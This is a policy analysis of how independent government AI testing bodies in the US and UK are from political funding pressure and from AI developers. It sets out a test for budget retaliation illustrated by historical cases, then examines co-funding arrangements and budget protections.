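Publishing unfavorable results about domestic firms is the hardest measure of independence to satisfy, because those results can upset companies that the government wants to support. A body that publishes only bad news about foreign competitors has not shown much independence. By this measure, the center's record since 2024 is poor. The UK institute has a better record on American firms, but it has published little about British ones.

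An assessor should calculate each measure separately for domestic and foreign developers. Otherwise, a few quick reports on Chinese models could hide a long period without any on American ones. An assessor can also use company statements and system cards to list the models that a body is known to have tested, then look for a report on each. For the US center, those models would include Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, which it tested in 2026. NIST's list includes no assessment of either.

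## Recognizing retaliation against bodies that report unwelcome findings

Funding retaliation means cutting, withholding or threatening a body's money because of what it found. A budget cut after a testing body publishes an unwelcome finding does not prove retaliation, because governments cut budgets for many reasons. Anyone who alleges it also needs evidence of the motive, and officials who want to punish a body seldom admit it.

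### A test for retaliation

A cut looks like retaliation if it meets five conditions:

1. The body had reported a specific finding that people can name.
2. The finding offended someone who controls the budget or can sway those who do.
3. The cut, or the attempt at one, came soon after the finding, usually in the next budget round or two.
4. Comparable bodies in the same department or bill lost less.
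5. No other explanation fits the facts better.

The timing of a cut proves little by itself, because a body that publishes every month will always have published something shortly before. Comparing the body's funding with that of similar bodies is more useful, since a government that only wants to save money will usually cut those too. An official's own words can outweigh both kinds of evidence, for example if a minister names the finding as the reason for a cut, even a small one.

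The test also works for dismissals, although they involve no sum to compare. An attempt at retaliation counts even if a legislature rejects it, because staff who saw it may be more cautious in their next report.

### The battery additive, 1953

One of the clearest cases happened at the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, the agency that now houses the US center. Time magazine reported that the bureau ruled AD-X2, an additive that was supposed to make car batteries last longer, worthless in each of three tests. In March 1953 the new commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, dismissed the bureau's director, Allen Astin.

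Weeks tied the dismissal to the finding, accusing the bureau of not being "sufficiently objective" about AD-X2. Martin writes in *Acid Test*, a history of the affair, that Weeks saw the result as an attack on small business and wanted friendlier leadership at the bureau. The fact that new administrations often want their own people in senior posts doesn't explain why Weeks brought up the battery tests.

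Dozens of scientific organizations condemned the dismissal, and Weeks backed down. On May 1, Astin defended the bureau's values before about 500 physicists (APS News, *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend Federal Science*, 2024). He remained director until 1969 (Schooley, *Allen V. Astin*, NIST website).

Scientists could defend Astin because they knew what the bureau had found and could judge whether its tests were sound. An AI testing body that keeps its results inside government would have trouble getting the same help.

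### Back surgery and the health research agency, 1995

The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR), created in 1989, studied which medical treatments work and issued guidelines for doctors. Its panel on low back pain found little evidence for surgery as a first treatment and recommended trying other treatments before it, according to The Incidental Economist's *The strange tale of back pain and AHCPR*. The agency published that advice in 1994.

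The advice threatened surgeons' income. An association of back surgeons tried to get the agency defunded in 1995, according to a history of the agency quoted in The New Republic's *The North American Spine Society Has A Track Record*. Managed Care (1999) reported that a group of Texas spine surgeons and their professional societies took their complaints to the state's members of Congress.

Some members of Congress wanted to abolish the agency. A few Republican senators helped save it, but Congress cut its $159 million budget by 21 percent, to about $126 million. *Managed Care* reports a cut of half the budget, which may refer to an earlier proposal.

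Republicans might have cut the agency even without pressure from the surgeons. The blog Health Policy Exchange (2013) points out that people associated the agency with President Clinton's failed health plan, and that it had few defenders after Republicans won Congress in 1994. But in the year Congress cut the agency, it increased the budget of the much larger National Institutes of Health, so it was not cutting health research in general. The surgeons probably made a vulnerable agency's position worse.

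To survive, the agency stopped writing the guidelines that had caused the trouble. It had issued 19, on subjects from pressure ulcers to angina, before it stopped in 1996 and supplied evidence for others to use instead. It kept about four-fifths of its money. When Congress renewed the agency in 1999, it also removed the word "policy" from the agency's name.

### The Office of Technology Assessment, 1995

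The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on science and technology. In 1995 it had 190 employees and a budget of $21.97 million, and it produced about 50 publications a year, according to AIP's *On the Edge* (1995). Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, governed it. That March, Senator Connie Mack, who chaired the subcommittee that controlled its funding, announced plans to end that funding. The office closed at the end of September.

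The closing of Congress's Office of Technology Assessment is a weaker example of retaliation because nobody has tied it to a recent finding. Some accounts trace Republican hostility to the office's skeptical reports on President Reagan's missile defense program, but those appeared in the 1980s. *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995) described the office as widely praised for its impartiality.

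The Republicans' public explanation fits the facts fairly well. They had promised to shrink Congress's own staff, and the Foundation for American Innovation attributes the closing to that pledge. Some also argued that the Congressional Research Service could do much of the same work. But Congress kept its three larger support agencies, so a general wish to save money doesn't explain why it closed only this one. Congress may have chosen the office simply because it was small and few voters had heard of it.

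Congress never repealed the law that set up the Office of Technology Assessment, so the office still legally exists, but it has no money or staff. Congress could defund the US center in the same way even if the bill to authorize it passed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) mentions that Congress has been building a replacement inside the Government Accountability Office since 2002. Some of the office's work therefore resumed, but only after a gap of several years.

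### Firearm research, 1996

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began publishing research on guns in the early 1990s. One study found that having a gun at home didn't necessarily make people safer. Mark Rosenberg, who led the research, told ABC News that the National Rifle Association (NRA) disliked the results and stepped up its attack on the program. Good Morning America published the interview and reported that the NRA had not responded to a request for comment.

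Representative Jay Dickey, a lifelong NRA member, added a rider (a condition on how an agency may use its money) to the 1996 spending bill. It barred the CDC from using its injury prevention funds to "advocate or promote gun control". According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, Congress also cut the CDC's budget by $2.6 million, exactly what the agency had spent on gun research the year before. Good Morning America reports that the money was instead moved from gun research to other research, such as work on brain injuries.

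The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How the NRA Suppressed Gun Violence Research* quotes the NRA's complaint that the CDC was producing "anti-gun propaganda". If the agency had been campaigning with public money, Congress would have had a legitimate reason to stop it, but the rider alone would have done that. The matching cut also removed the money for the research itself, so this case meets the test well, even though several years passed between the first findings and the cut.

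The sum was tiny by the standards of a federal agency. Aimed at a single subject, it was enough to nearly end the work.

### What happened to the research afterward

Self-censorship means avoiding permitted work for fear of punishment. It is hard to measure because researchers publish less both when they lose funding and when they are afraid.

The rider did not forbid research on guns, but it did not clearly separate research from advocacy. Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues write in *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action* that it left CDC officials and researchers uncertain about what they could study. Rosenberg has said that members of Congress could write to a research center and accuse it of breaking the rule, and that answering could take months. An administrator could avoid such accusations by funding research on other subjects.

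The publication record is consistent with this. According to Congressional Digest, a study in JAMA Internal Medicine found that publications on gun violence fell by 64 percent between 1998 and 2012, and the number of researchers in the field fell too. A decline starting two years after the rider is plausible, since projects take time to finish and publish. Ladapo and colleagues used a stronger design, comparing publications on firearms and young people with other research before and after the rider, which can rule out a general decline in medical publishing. Neither result separates the effects of fear from those of lost money.

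How the research restarted is better evidence of fear. The rider stayed in force, but the government clarified its meaning in 2013, after the Newtown school shooting. Lott (2019) testified to Congress that the National Institute of Justice made $2 million in awards in October 2013, that NIH made awards from 2014, and that a CDC-funded study appeared in November 2015. That was more than four years before Congress gave the CDC new money for the subject. The CDC could therefore do at least some gun research under the rider, and for most of two decades it had been more cautious than the wording required.

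Congress agreed in December 2019 to provide $25 million for gun research. *Study shows impact of federal funding on gun violence research*, in Yale Daily News, describes a study of the renewed funding's effect whose senior author was Megan Ranney, Yale's public health dean. From 2020 to 2022, the CDC awarded about $49 million and the NIH $100.5 million. Medical Xpress (2024) reported that registered clinical trials rose by 90 percent and publications by 86 percent compared with 2017–2019. Gun deaths also rose sharply in 2020, which probably drew some researchers to the subject, so the money may not account for all of the increase.

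Congress took away $2.6 million for gun violence research in 1996 and didn't restore dedicated funding for more than 20 years. By then, many researchers who might have specialized in the subject had built careers in other fields. KFF Health News' *Congress to fund gun violence research for the first time since 1990s* cites a 2017 analysis that found gun research received less than 1 percent of the funding for sepsis, which kills about as many people.

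### The labor statistics commissioner, 2025

On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the American economy had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also lowered its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. Within hours, President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed without evidence that the numbers were rigged.

The president removed the commissioner rather than cutting the bureau's funding, but his own account shows that it was retaliation. The finding, the offended party and the timing are all clear. Economists had raised real concerns about the bureau's data, particularly falling survey response rates. But replacing the commissioner would not make more employers respond, and the bureau routinely revises its figures as late responses arrive.

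McEntarfer's dismissal resembles Astin's in 1953. Economists and former commissioners protested, but unlike Astin, she did not get her job back.

### The Government Accountability Office, 2025 and 2026

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch for Congress and judges whether presidents have broken the Impoundment Control Act, a 1974 law that limits their power to withhold money Congress has provided. GAO's *Institute of Museum and Library Services*, a decision dated June 16, 2025, found that the agency that funds museums and libraries had illegally withheld grants and other money.

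Six days later, House Republicans released a spending bill that would cut GAO's budget by $396.5 million, to $415.4 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Deep Cuts to GAO Proposed in House Legislative Spending Measure* (2025). The museum decision probably didn't cause the cut, because staff would have started drafting the bill earlier. But the dispute was already under way on May 30, when the White House budget office (OMB, 2025) wrote to GAO about some 50 open inquiries and denied breaking the law.

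The table shows the changes the House committee proposed to the previous year's budgets for GAO and two other bodies that serve Congress.

| Body | House bill for 2026 | House bill for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| GAO | −49% | −25% |
| Library of Congress | −10% | +3% |
| Congressional Research Service, part of the Library | +4% | +3% |

The percentages are based on the amounts in the House Appropriations Committee's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025) and *Legislative Branch Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026). GAO fared far worse than the others in both years. The Library of Congress is an imperfect comparison for 2026, because Trump had fired its head in May 2025 and Democrats called its cut political too.

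Republicans gave several reasons for the GAO cuts. David Valadao, who chaired the subcommittee, spoke of leading by example with "responsible funding decreases" (Roll Call, *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill*, 2025). Tom Cole, the full committee's chair, said there was a sense that GAO had not been responsive enough to the House majority (Roll Call, *House appropriators approve Legislative Branch bill with GAO cuts*, 2025). His remark is closer to a complaint about GAO's conduct than an argument that savings were needed. In its 2026 report, the committee didn't explain the cut, and it credited GAO's recommendations with the potential to save billions of dollars. The summary of the 2027 bill mentions "streamlining research and support agencies", but the same bill increases funding for the Congressional Research Service and the Congressional Budget Office.

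Both bills also barred GAO from suing the administration under the 1974 law without Congress's permission. The ban would save little money, but it would weaken GAO's ability to enforce the findings that had angered the White House. The ban and the comparisons together make retaliation the best explanation, although Cole's complaint leaves some doubt about which part of GAO's work had caused offense.

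The first attempt failed when the final act for 2026 kept GAO's funding flat and dropped the lawsuit ban (Government Executive, 2025). The second is undecided. House Appropriations Democrats estimate that the 2027 House bill would force GAO to lay off more than 1,000 people, but the Senate's November draft would raise GAO's budget by nearly 6 percent, to $860 million, and contains no lawsuit ban (Heller, 2026, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*).

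GAO has continued to publish. In September 2026, as the president planned to cancel $810 million, it reaffirmed that "pocket rescissions" are illegal, according to Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026). In a pocket rescission, a president asks Congress to cancel money so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before Congress has acted.

A new leader could change GAO more than the budget fight has. Its longtime head retired in 2025, and the president has nominated Eric Ueland, a senior official at the White House budget office (Krawzak, 2026, *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*). If the Senate confirms Ueland, an official from the office that disputes GAO's findings will lead GAO. *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee* (Heckman, 2026) reported that a committee had advanced the nomination by December 1, but that Senator Thom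 Tillis, a Republican, was keeping it out of a planned group vote.

### Withholding the inspectors general's money, 2025

Inspectors general are watchdogs inside federal agencies, and a council provides them with shared services, including websites and computer systems. On September 26, 2025, the White House budget office told the council it would not release the council's funding for the coming fiscal year, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it* (2025).

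The council supports the work of 28 inspector general offices, and at least 15 oversight websites went offline, according to a letter from two House Democrats, Garcia and Raskin (2025). Congress had not cut the council's funding. The government shutdown that began days later didn't cause the loss of funding either, because the money was in a fund that doesn't expire. In a court complaint, the ethics group CREW (2025) put the sum at roughly $28 million.

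The budget office called inspectors general corrupt and partisan. That shows hostility to their work, but the office named no particular report, so the case doesn't meet the first condition. The hostility was part of a wider pattern in which the president had fired nearly 20 inspectors general by June 2026, according to *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026).

A rival explanation appeared later, when GAO found that the council often missed requirements in investigating complaints against inspectors general. Newhouse (2026) reported in *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill* that House Republicans cited those flaws in July 2026 to support a bill to abolish the council. GAO published its finding months after the budget office had withheld the money, so the finding is a better argument for the bill than for the withholding.

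Two senior Republican senators, Collins and Grassley (2025), wrote to the budget office within days to demand an explanation. In November the budget office released nearly $4.3 million, about 15 percent of the sum in CREW's complaint, to last until January 30. Inspectors general have since produced fewer reports, but that is weak evidence of self-censorship because their offices have also shrunk, and smaller offices produce fewer reports. *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026) found that the average office in a Cabinet department has lost 19 percent of its staff since the end of 2024.

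### How the cases compare

| Case | Named finding | Offended party with power | Close in time | Worse than peers | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Standards, 1953 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No cut | Weak |
| AHCPR, 1995 | Yes | Through lobbying | Yes | Yes | Partial |
| Technology Assessment, 1995 | Disputed | Yes | No | Yes | Strong |
| CDC, 1996 | Yes | Through lobbying | Several years | Yes | Partial |
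| Labor statistics, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Hours | No cut | Weak |
| GAO, 2025 and 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak |
| Inspectors general, 2025 | No | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Weak |

In the AHCPR and CDC cases, people outside government took offense and worked through sympathetic members of Congress. AI developers could do the same. They have more money than the back surgeons in the AHCPR case, and they already have direct access to Cabinet members. In June 2026, for example, Amazon phoned the Treasury secretary.

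The bodies that recovered quickly had defenders whom the governing party could not easily ignore. Scientists defended Astin, and Republican senators helped save AHCPR from abolition and pressed for the inspectors general's funding. Democrats' protests alone did not change the House committee's party-line vote on GAO.

### Whether AI testing bodies have lost money over a finding

The published budgets of the US center and the UK institute show no cut that meets the test. Congress's ceiling for the center was the same in 2026 as in 2024, and the March 2025 dismissals at NIST reportedly included no technical staff.

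The cut planned for the UK institute in 2025 comes closest to being suspicious. It meets the condition about peers, since most comparable programs were due to grow. But it has no known link to a finding that offended a minister, and the government has since added far more money than it planned to cut.

Retaliation on a smaller scale might not show up in published budgets, because the Commerce Department could give the center less than its funding ceiling without announcing it. Published figures for testing bodies in several other countries are even less detailed.

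Officials have also put pressure on testing bodies without cutting their budgets. The White House reportedly removed Collin Burns over a past employer, had the center pause its public reports, and interrupted the UK institute's access to new models. No public account ties any of these actions to a particular test result.

The lack of a known case of retaliation is only mildly reassuring, because neither body has done much to provoke it. The center's recent reports have mostly been about Chinese models, and the American developers that the UK institute criticizes don't decide its budget. A body that had learned to avoid reporting unwelcome findings would also have no history of retaliation.

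Suppose the center published a damaging report on a leading American model shortly before its launch, and the developer complained to the White House. The next spending plan then gave the center $4 million, while NIST's other AI work kept its full funding. That would meet the first four conditions, but outsiders could tell that the center's funding had been cut only if they knew what it had received before.

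## Taking money from companies and charities

Managers of a public testing body who fear a budget cut may look for money that ministers and legislators don't control. One option is co-funding, in which companies, charities or other governments help pay for a program the body runs. This can make the program much larger, but the companies most willing to give include the developers whose models the body tests.

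### What American law allows

Congress decides how much a US agency spends, and an agency that added private money to its appropriation would be evading that decision. Officials who receive money for the government must therefore normally deposit it in the Treasury, and the agency can't spend it without a new appropriation. It is also a crime, with some exceptions, for a private organization to supplement a federal employee's salary for government work, so a company could not make up the difference between a tester's pay at NIST and the market rate.

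Congress has made some exceptions, including one that lets the commerce secretary accept gifts that help the department's work. Gifts of money go into a separate Treasury fund, and the secretary decides how to spend them. A gift could therefore protect the US center from a cut by Congress, but not from a secretary who opposed it.

Federal laboratories can also sign cooperative research and development agreements with companies. Both sides may contribute staff and equipment. The company may also contribute money, but the laboratory may not pay the company.

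### Scale AI's chemistry test

One of these agreements produced DualChem, a test of how AI models handle chemistry questions whose answers have both harmless and dangerous uses. The center and Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, announced their partnership in February 2025. Scale released the test in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

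The test has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. Scale ran it on about 30 leading models. They generally got about half the questions right, and the best scored about 67 percent. The models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could have a dangerous use.

FedScoop doesn't mention either side paying the other, and the law bars NIST from paying Scale under the agreement. The center apparently got a new test and contributed only its staff's time. Scale got a government partner for its product and a better chance of more such work. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the company could "easily go build this over and over again" for other subjects.

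Fenkell also said that the government, not Scale, chose chemistry as the subject. But Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49 percent of Scale four months after the partnership began. The government may therefore judge Meta and its competitors using a test from a company that Meta nearly half owns. Scale keeps the questions private, so an assessor should ask whether the center has a copy. Without one, the center would lose the test if Scale left.

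### The proposed NIST foundation

A foundation would let donors give to NIST on a larger scale. The Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act would create a nonprofit Foundation for Standards and Metrology. *Effort to Create Fundraising Arm for NIST Advances in House* (Brazille, 2024) describes the foundation as dedicated to raising money for NIST. Congress has set up similar foundations for the National Institutes of Health, the CDC and the agriculture and energy departments, according to *The Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

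Representative Haley Stevens, one of the sponsors, gave a shortage of public money as a reason, saying that recent budgets "have not fully funded" NIST's work, according to MeriTalk's *House Bill to Establish Foundation to Support NIST Partnerships*. Ripon Advance's *Young, Fischer unveil bipartisan bill to establish NIST nonprofit foundation* reports that four former NIST directors, the semiconductor industry's trade association and several policy groups supported the Senate version, and that the House Science Committee approved its own version unanimously.

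The bill did not become law in that Congress. Sponsors reintroduced it in both chambers, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan bill to foster public-private partnerships for NIST reintroduced in House, Senate*. By February 2026, the Senate bill had not advanced since its introduction in April 2025, according to AIP's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act of 2025* (2025). The foundation remains a proposal and has received no money.

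Donors and scientists may still deal with each other directly when the money passes through a separate foundation. In 2018 NIH ended a $100 million trial on the health effects of moderate drinking. Alcohol companies had promised about two-thirds of the money through NIH's foundation. An internal review found that NIH staff had courted the companies and seemed to have framed the research in a way that favored finding a benefit from drinking. A NIST foundation that used developers' money to test those developers' models would run the same risk. Using the money for laboratory equipment or basic research on measurement would be safer.

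### Lobbying for a larger center

Companies and charities can also press Congress to give the center more public money, without donating to NIST themselves. In 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation organized a letter supporting more funding for NIST. About two dozen advocacy groups, academic institutions and AI companies signed it, according to MacKenzie in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*.

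MacKenzie presented the 2026 act as a major increase for NIST, but it did not raise the ceiling on the center's funding. The budget contains no evidence that the letter helped the center.

Some of the pressure comes from organizations that depend on charities. In 2026, the news site Transformer argued for a stronger center. It had earlier disclosed in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that its main funder was Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of AI safety research. An assessor shouldn't count groups with the same funder as independent voices, though the funding is no reason to dismiss Transformer's arguments.

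AI companies have good commercial reasons to want a capable tester. It finds faults for free before customers do, and a good result from government experts is more convincing than a company's own. In 2026, for example, Anthropic cited the center's researchers to defend its safeguards. Companies may also hope that a respected federal tester will persuade Congress that stricter regulation is unnecessary.

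A company can also benefit from a weak tester, which is less likely to find a fault that delays a launch but still lets the company advertise that the government tested its model. A company might therefore support a larger budget for the center while opposing its right to publish results. An assessor should check what else a company asked Congress for before treating its support as support for independent testing.

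### The Alignment Project

British departments can accept donations more easily. Treasury rules require them to record gifts, and Parliament approves the income a department may keep. Partners can also pay researchers directly as part of a shared program, so the money never enters the department's budget.

The UK institute's Alignment Project combines several of these methods. It pays outside researchers to study alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. The project started in July 2025 with over £15 million. In February 2026 it added new partners and another £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

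| Partner | Contribution | Published amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cash | £5.6 million ($7.5 million) |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud computing credits | Up to £5 million |
| Canada, through CIFAR | Grants to Canadian researchers | C$1 million (about £0.5 million) |
| Anthropic | Computing | None |
| Microsoft | Funding, form not specified | None |
| Schmidt Sciences, a charity | Not specified | None |

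Other partners include the Australian government's testing body, two British public funding agencies, and several smaller charities and investors. The Amazon figure comes from the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which leaves unclear whether the credits count toward the £15 million. If they do, the published amounts add up to about £11 million of the £27 million. Nobody has published a breakdown of the other £16 million, so outsiders can't calculate the British taxpayer's share.

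Cloud credits are also hard to compare with cash. A researcher can't pay an assistant with them, and providing £5 million of computing at list price probably costs Amazon less than £5 million.

A partner's contribution can be quite separate from the rest of the project's funding. Canada's added to the international total, but it went to Canada's own researchers. CIFAR used the money for four projects, all at Canadian universities, and gave each C$165,000 for a year with a possible second year, according to Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*.

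The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* explains that the grants go directly to the organizations that host the research. None were for the UK institute's own testers. But someone who read only the headline of UKTN's *OpenAI and Microsoft pledge millions to fund UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) could think that two developers were paying for the body that tests them.

### Who chooses the grants

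The UK institute runs most of the selection. More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions. The institute's researchers, acting as "research sponsors", reviewed the eligible ones, and 101 made the shortlist. The sponsors then helped those applicants improve their proposals.

Sponsors could not judge the full proposals, because they might favor projects they had worked on. A separate panel assessed the proposals and a selection board made the decisions, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Sixty projects won funding, an average of about £450,000 each if they share the full £27 million.

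The partners also have some influence over the grants. Under the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, each funder can score applications by its own criteria and set its own grant terms. It isn't clear whether a low score from one partner could stop a grant or would only stop that partner from funding it.

OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its gift did not influence the selection process and only paid for more of the projects that had already passed review. The dates support this, since applications closed in September 2025 and the institute planned to decide in November, three months before OpenAI announced the gift. Anthropic and Amazon were partners from the start, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

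Several of the project's expert advisers also have ties to AI companies or grant recipients. Transformer pointed out that Zico Kolter was on OpenAI's board. Another adviser was a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind, according to the AI Security Institute. A third, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the grants. The advisers guide the project's research focus, and the institute checks for conflicts of interest when it reviews applications. The institute could answer most doubts about these ties by publishing who stepped aside from which decisions.

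The research agency ARIA, one of the public partners, has a similar problem. Its chair, Matt Clifford, accepted a lobbying job with Anthropic in 2026 and intended to keep the ARIA post. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) and asked the minister what safeguards existed. There is no public evidence that Clifford's job with Anthropic affected any Alignment Project grant.

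### What the companies could influence

The developers could gain most from their funding's effect on which subjects the institute studies. Alignment research produces methods that they can use in their products, and it seldom embarrasses a particular company. If their funding moved the institute's researchers from testing to alignment, the developers would benefit even if every grant were well chosen.

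Grant recipients own what they invent, but the project gets a free license that it can pass on to others, perhaps including its partners. Limits on publication vary by funder and project, and applicants should ask the funder about them before releasing results. Some partners offer to buy shares in start-ups instead of giving grants, and these investors may want to keep results secret for commercial reasons.

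A greater danger to the testing itself is that the institute's leaders might go easier on a developer if they want another gift from it. There has been no sign of this in the record since February 2026, and the institute has kept publishing unfavorable findings about models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. An institute eager to please these donors would probably not have published those findings, though outsiders can't see whether it softened or dropped others.

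### The Challenge Fund

The AI Security Institute's £5 million Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, awards grants from government money, without company money. It offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project to universities and nonprofits in any country, according to the institute's *Grants*. Turner's *UK Gov Launches £5M Challenge Fund to Strengthen AI Security* reports that the fund gives priority to proposals for work that would not happen without the grant.

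The Challenge Fund has one funder and therefore one set of criteria, and no developer scores the applications. But it is small. OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project was larger than the Challenge Fund, and the Alignment Project's largest grants are five times the Challenge Fund's maximum grant. The Challenge Fund is also fully exposed to politics, because a minister who wanted to save money could close it to new applications without consulting any partner.

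### What stops if a partner leaves

Suppose a testing body gets £60 million a year from the government, about the same as the UK institute's planned core budget. It spends £20 million of this on 100 testers, at £200,000 each for pay, equipment and other costs. A company then offers £10 million a year. The body could pass the money to outside researchers or use it to hire 50 more testers. But the government could respond to the offer by cutting its own contribution by £10 million, in which case the company's money would pay for half of the existing testers.

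| | Outside grants | Extra testers | Replacing public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public money | £60 million | £60 million | £50 million |
| Company's money | £10 million | £10 million | £10 million |
| Testers while the company pays | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| Testers after it leaves | 100 | 100 | 50 |

If the company leaves in the first case, about 22 grants of the Alignment Project's average size end, and testing continues as before. In the second case, the body loses a third of its testers unless it cuts something else. In the third, it loses half its testers and has to persuade the government to restore funding that the government is already used to not providing.

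The risk that a company will withdraw its funding matters as much as the withdrawal itself. If losing the money would force a director to dismiss 50 people, the director has a strong reason to avoid offending the company, even if the company never mentions the money. That reason is much weaker if the director would only have to cancel a grant program.

The Alignment Project has already had such an interruption. In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round of grants for that summer (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). By August, the AI Security Institute said in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason, and no partner is known to have left. The institute continued to test models and publish reports.

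### Whether co-funding is worth the risk

The best argument for co-funding is that it pays for more research. New partners helped raise the Alignment Project's total by 80 percent in seven months, in a field where money is scarce. Transformer calculated that Open Philanthropy had spent only about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the year before the launch. Amazon's credits also let university researchers run experiments they could not otherwise afford.

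Supporters can also argue that outside money protects a body against political cuts, provided ministers don't control it. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, helps administer OpenAI's gift, and CIFAR pays the Canadian grants, so a British minister would find it hard to divert either. This arrangement best protects the testers' independence, but a testing body can't use those grants to keep its own staff after a cut.

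Charity money may not be much steadier than company money. Coefficient Giving's (formerly Open Philanthropy's) next wave of funding depends on the stock market listings of two AI companies, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). A slump in the AI industry could reduce gifts from both companies and charities, perhaps just as a government was also looking for savings.

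Dependence on developers could grow quickly. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic would provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity lab. That is more than seven times the Alignment Project's total. The "resources" may be mostly computing or access to models, and it is unclear what role, if any, the UK institute will have in the lab.

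A few rules would limit this dependence. Developers' money should not pay for testers or for tests of any developer's models. Partners should pay for the whole grant before it starts, so they can't threaten to withdraw halfway through. Developers should put their money into a common pool without scoring applications, and every researcher should have the same right to publish. The body should publish each partner's contribution and limit how much of a program one company can fund. OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project would have slightly exceeded a 20 percent limit.

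The other main objection is that a government can use outside money as an excuse to spend less. The government's plan to cut the institute's yearly budget came out three months after the Alignment Project began, but no public evidence links the two. The government has since promised £120 million, more than four times the project's total, so partners' money does not seem to have replaced public money so far.

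A partnership agreement can discourage that kind of replacement by requiring the government to maintain its own contribution. US federal grants to states often include such a condition. But if the partner leaves when the government breaks it, a body that has just lost public money loses the partner's money too. It would be better for the partner to stop funding new grants and finish paying for existing ones. The government would still lose something by making the cut, and researchers could complete their work.

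## Protecting the budget

A testing body can't safely pay its own staff with outside money, so its designers also need to make its public budget harder to cut. Legislatures have tried several ways of doing this for other organizations. A good design would keep the body working through a government shutdown, a president or minister who asks for a much smaller budget, a legislature that wants to cut its funding, and an executive that withholds money the legislature has provided, but no existing design does all four.

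### A budget line of its own

The simplest protection is a separate budget line, a sum that an appropriation reserves for one program. The US center has none, but another NIST program does. The Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which helps small manufacturers, received $175 million in both 2025 and 2026. The president requested nothing for it for 2027, but the House bill would still give it the same amount, according to Gates and Szakal.

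A separate budget line keeps the department from quietly moving the money and shows a program's supporters in Congress what they have to defend. The partnership has many supporters because it works with manufacturers in every state, while a testing body with about 30 staff would have fewer.

The budget line has protected the partnership's money better than its staff. NIST's layoffs during the 2025 shutdown were in this program, and Congress had to cancel them. A budget line also makes a program easier to oppose, because a president can request zero for it. The US center's share of a $1.2 billion account is harder for opponents in Congress to single out, but much easier for the Commerce Department to shrink. Congress has shown no sign of wanting to close the center, so a budget line would probably help it more than hurt it.

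A line in a one-year appropriation does nothing in a shutdown, because it runs out along with the rest of the act.

### Money that lasts

Congress can also let an agency spend an appropriation over several years, or until the money runs out, in which case budget staff call it no-year money. Congress can provide money years in advance as well. The Congressional Research Service counts $1.39 billion that two earlier laws had already provided for commerce, justice and science agencies in fiscal year 2026.

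NIST's research account already holds no-year money, so the US center's funds don't expire when the fiscal year ends on September 30. NIST still partly closed during the 2025 shutdown, even though the account had carried over about five weeks of laboratory funding. NIST may have needed that money for existing projects. An institute that wants to stay open during a shutdown needs a reserve set aside for that purpose.

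A hostile legislature can take back unspent money only by passing a law, which is harder than letting a yearly appropriation run out. But legislators looking for savings may conclude from a large reserve that the institute doesn't need the money.

### When the executive withholds the money

All these protections assume that the executive branch will release what Congress provides. An impoundment is a delay or refusal to do so, whether through action or inaction, as GAO's *Impoundment Control Act* explains. The 1974 act of that name allows two kinds:

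- In a deferral, an agency delays spending to prepare for contingencies, to save money through greater efficiency, or because another law specifically allows it. A policy disagreement is not a valid reason, and the delay can't extend past the end of the fiscal year.
- In a rescission, the president asks Congress to cancel money, for policy or any other reason. The executive can withhold it for 45 days of continuous session while Congress considers the request. If Congress doesn't pass a bill, the executive must release the money.

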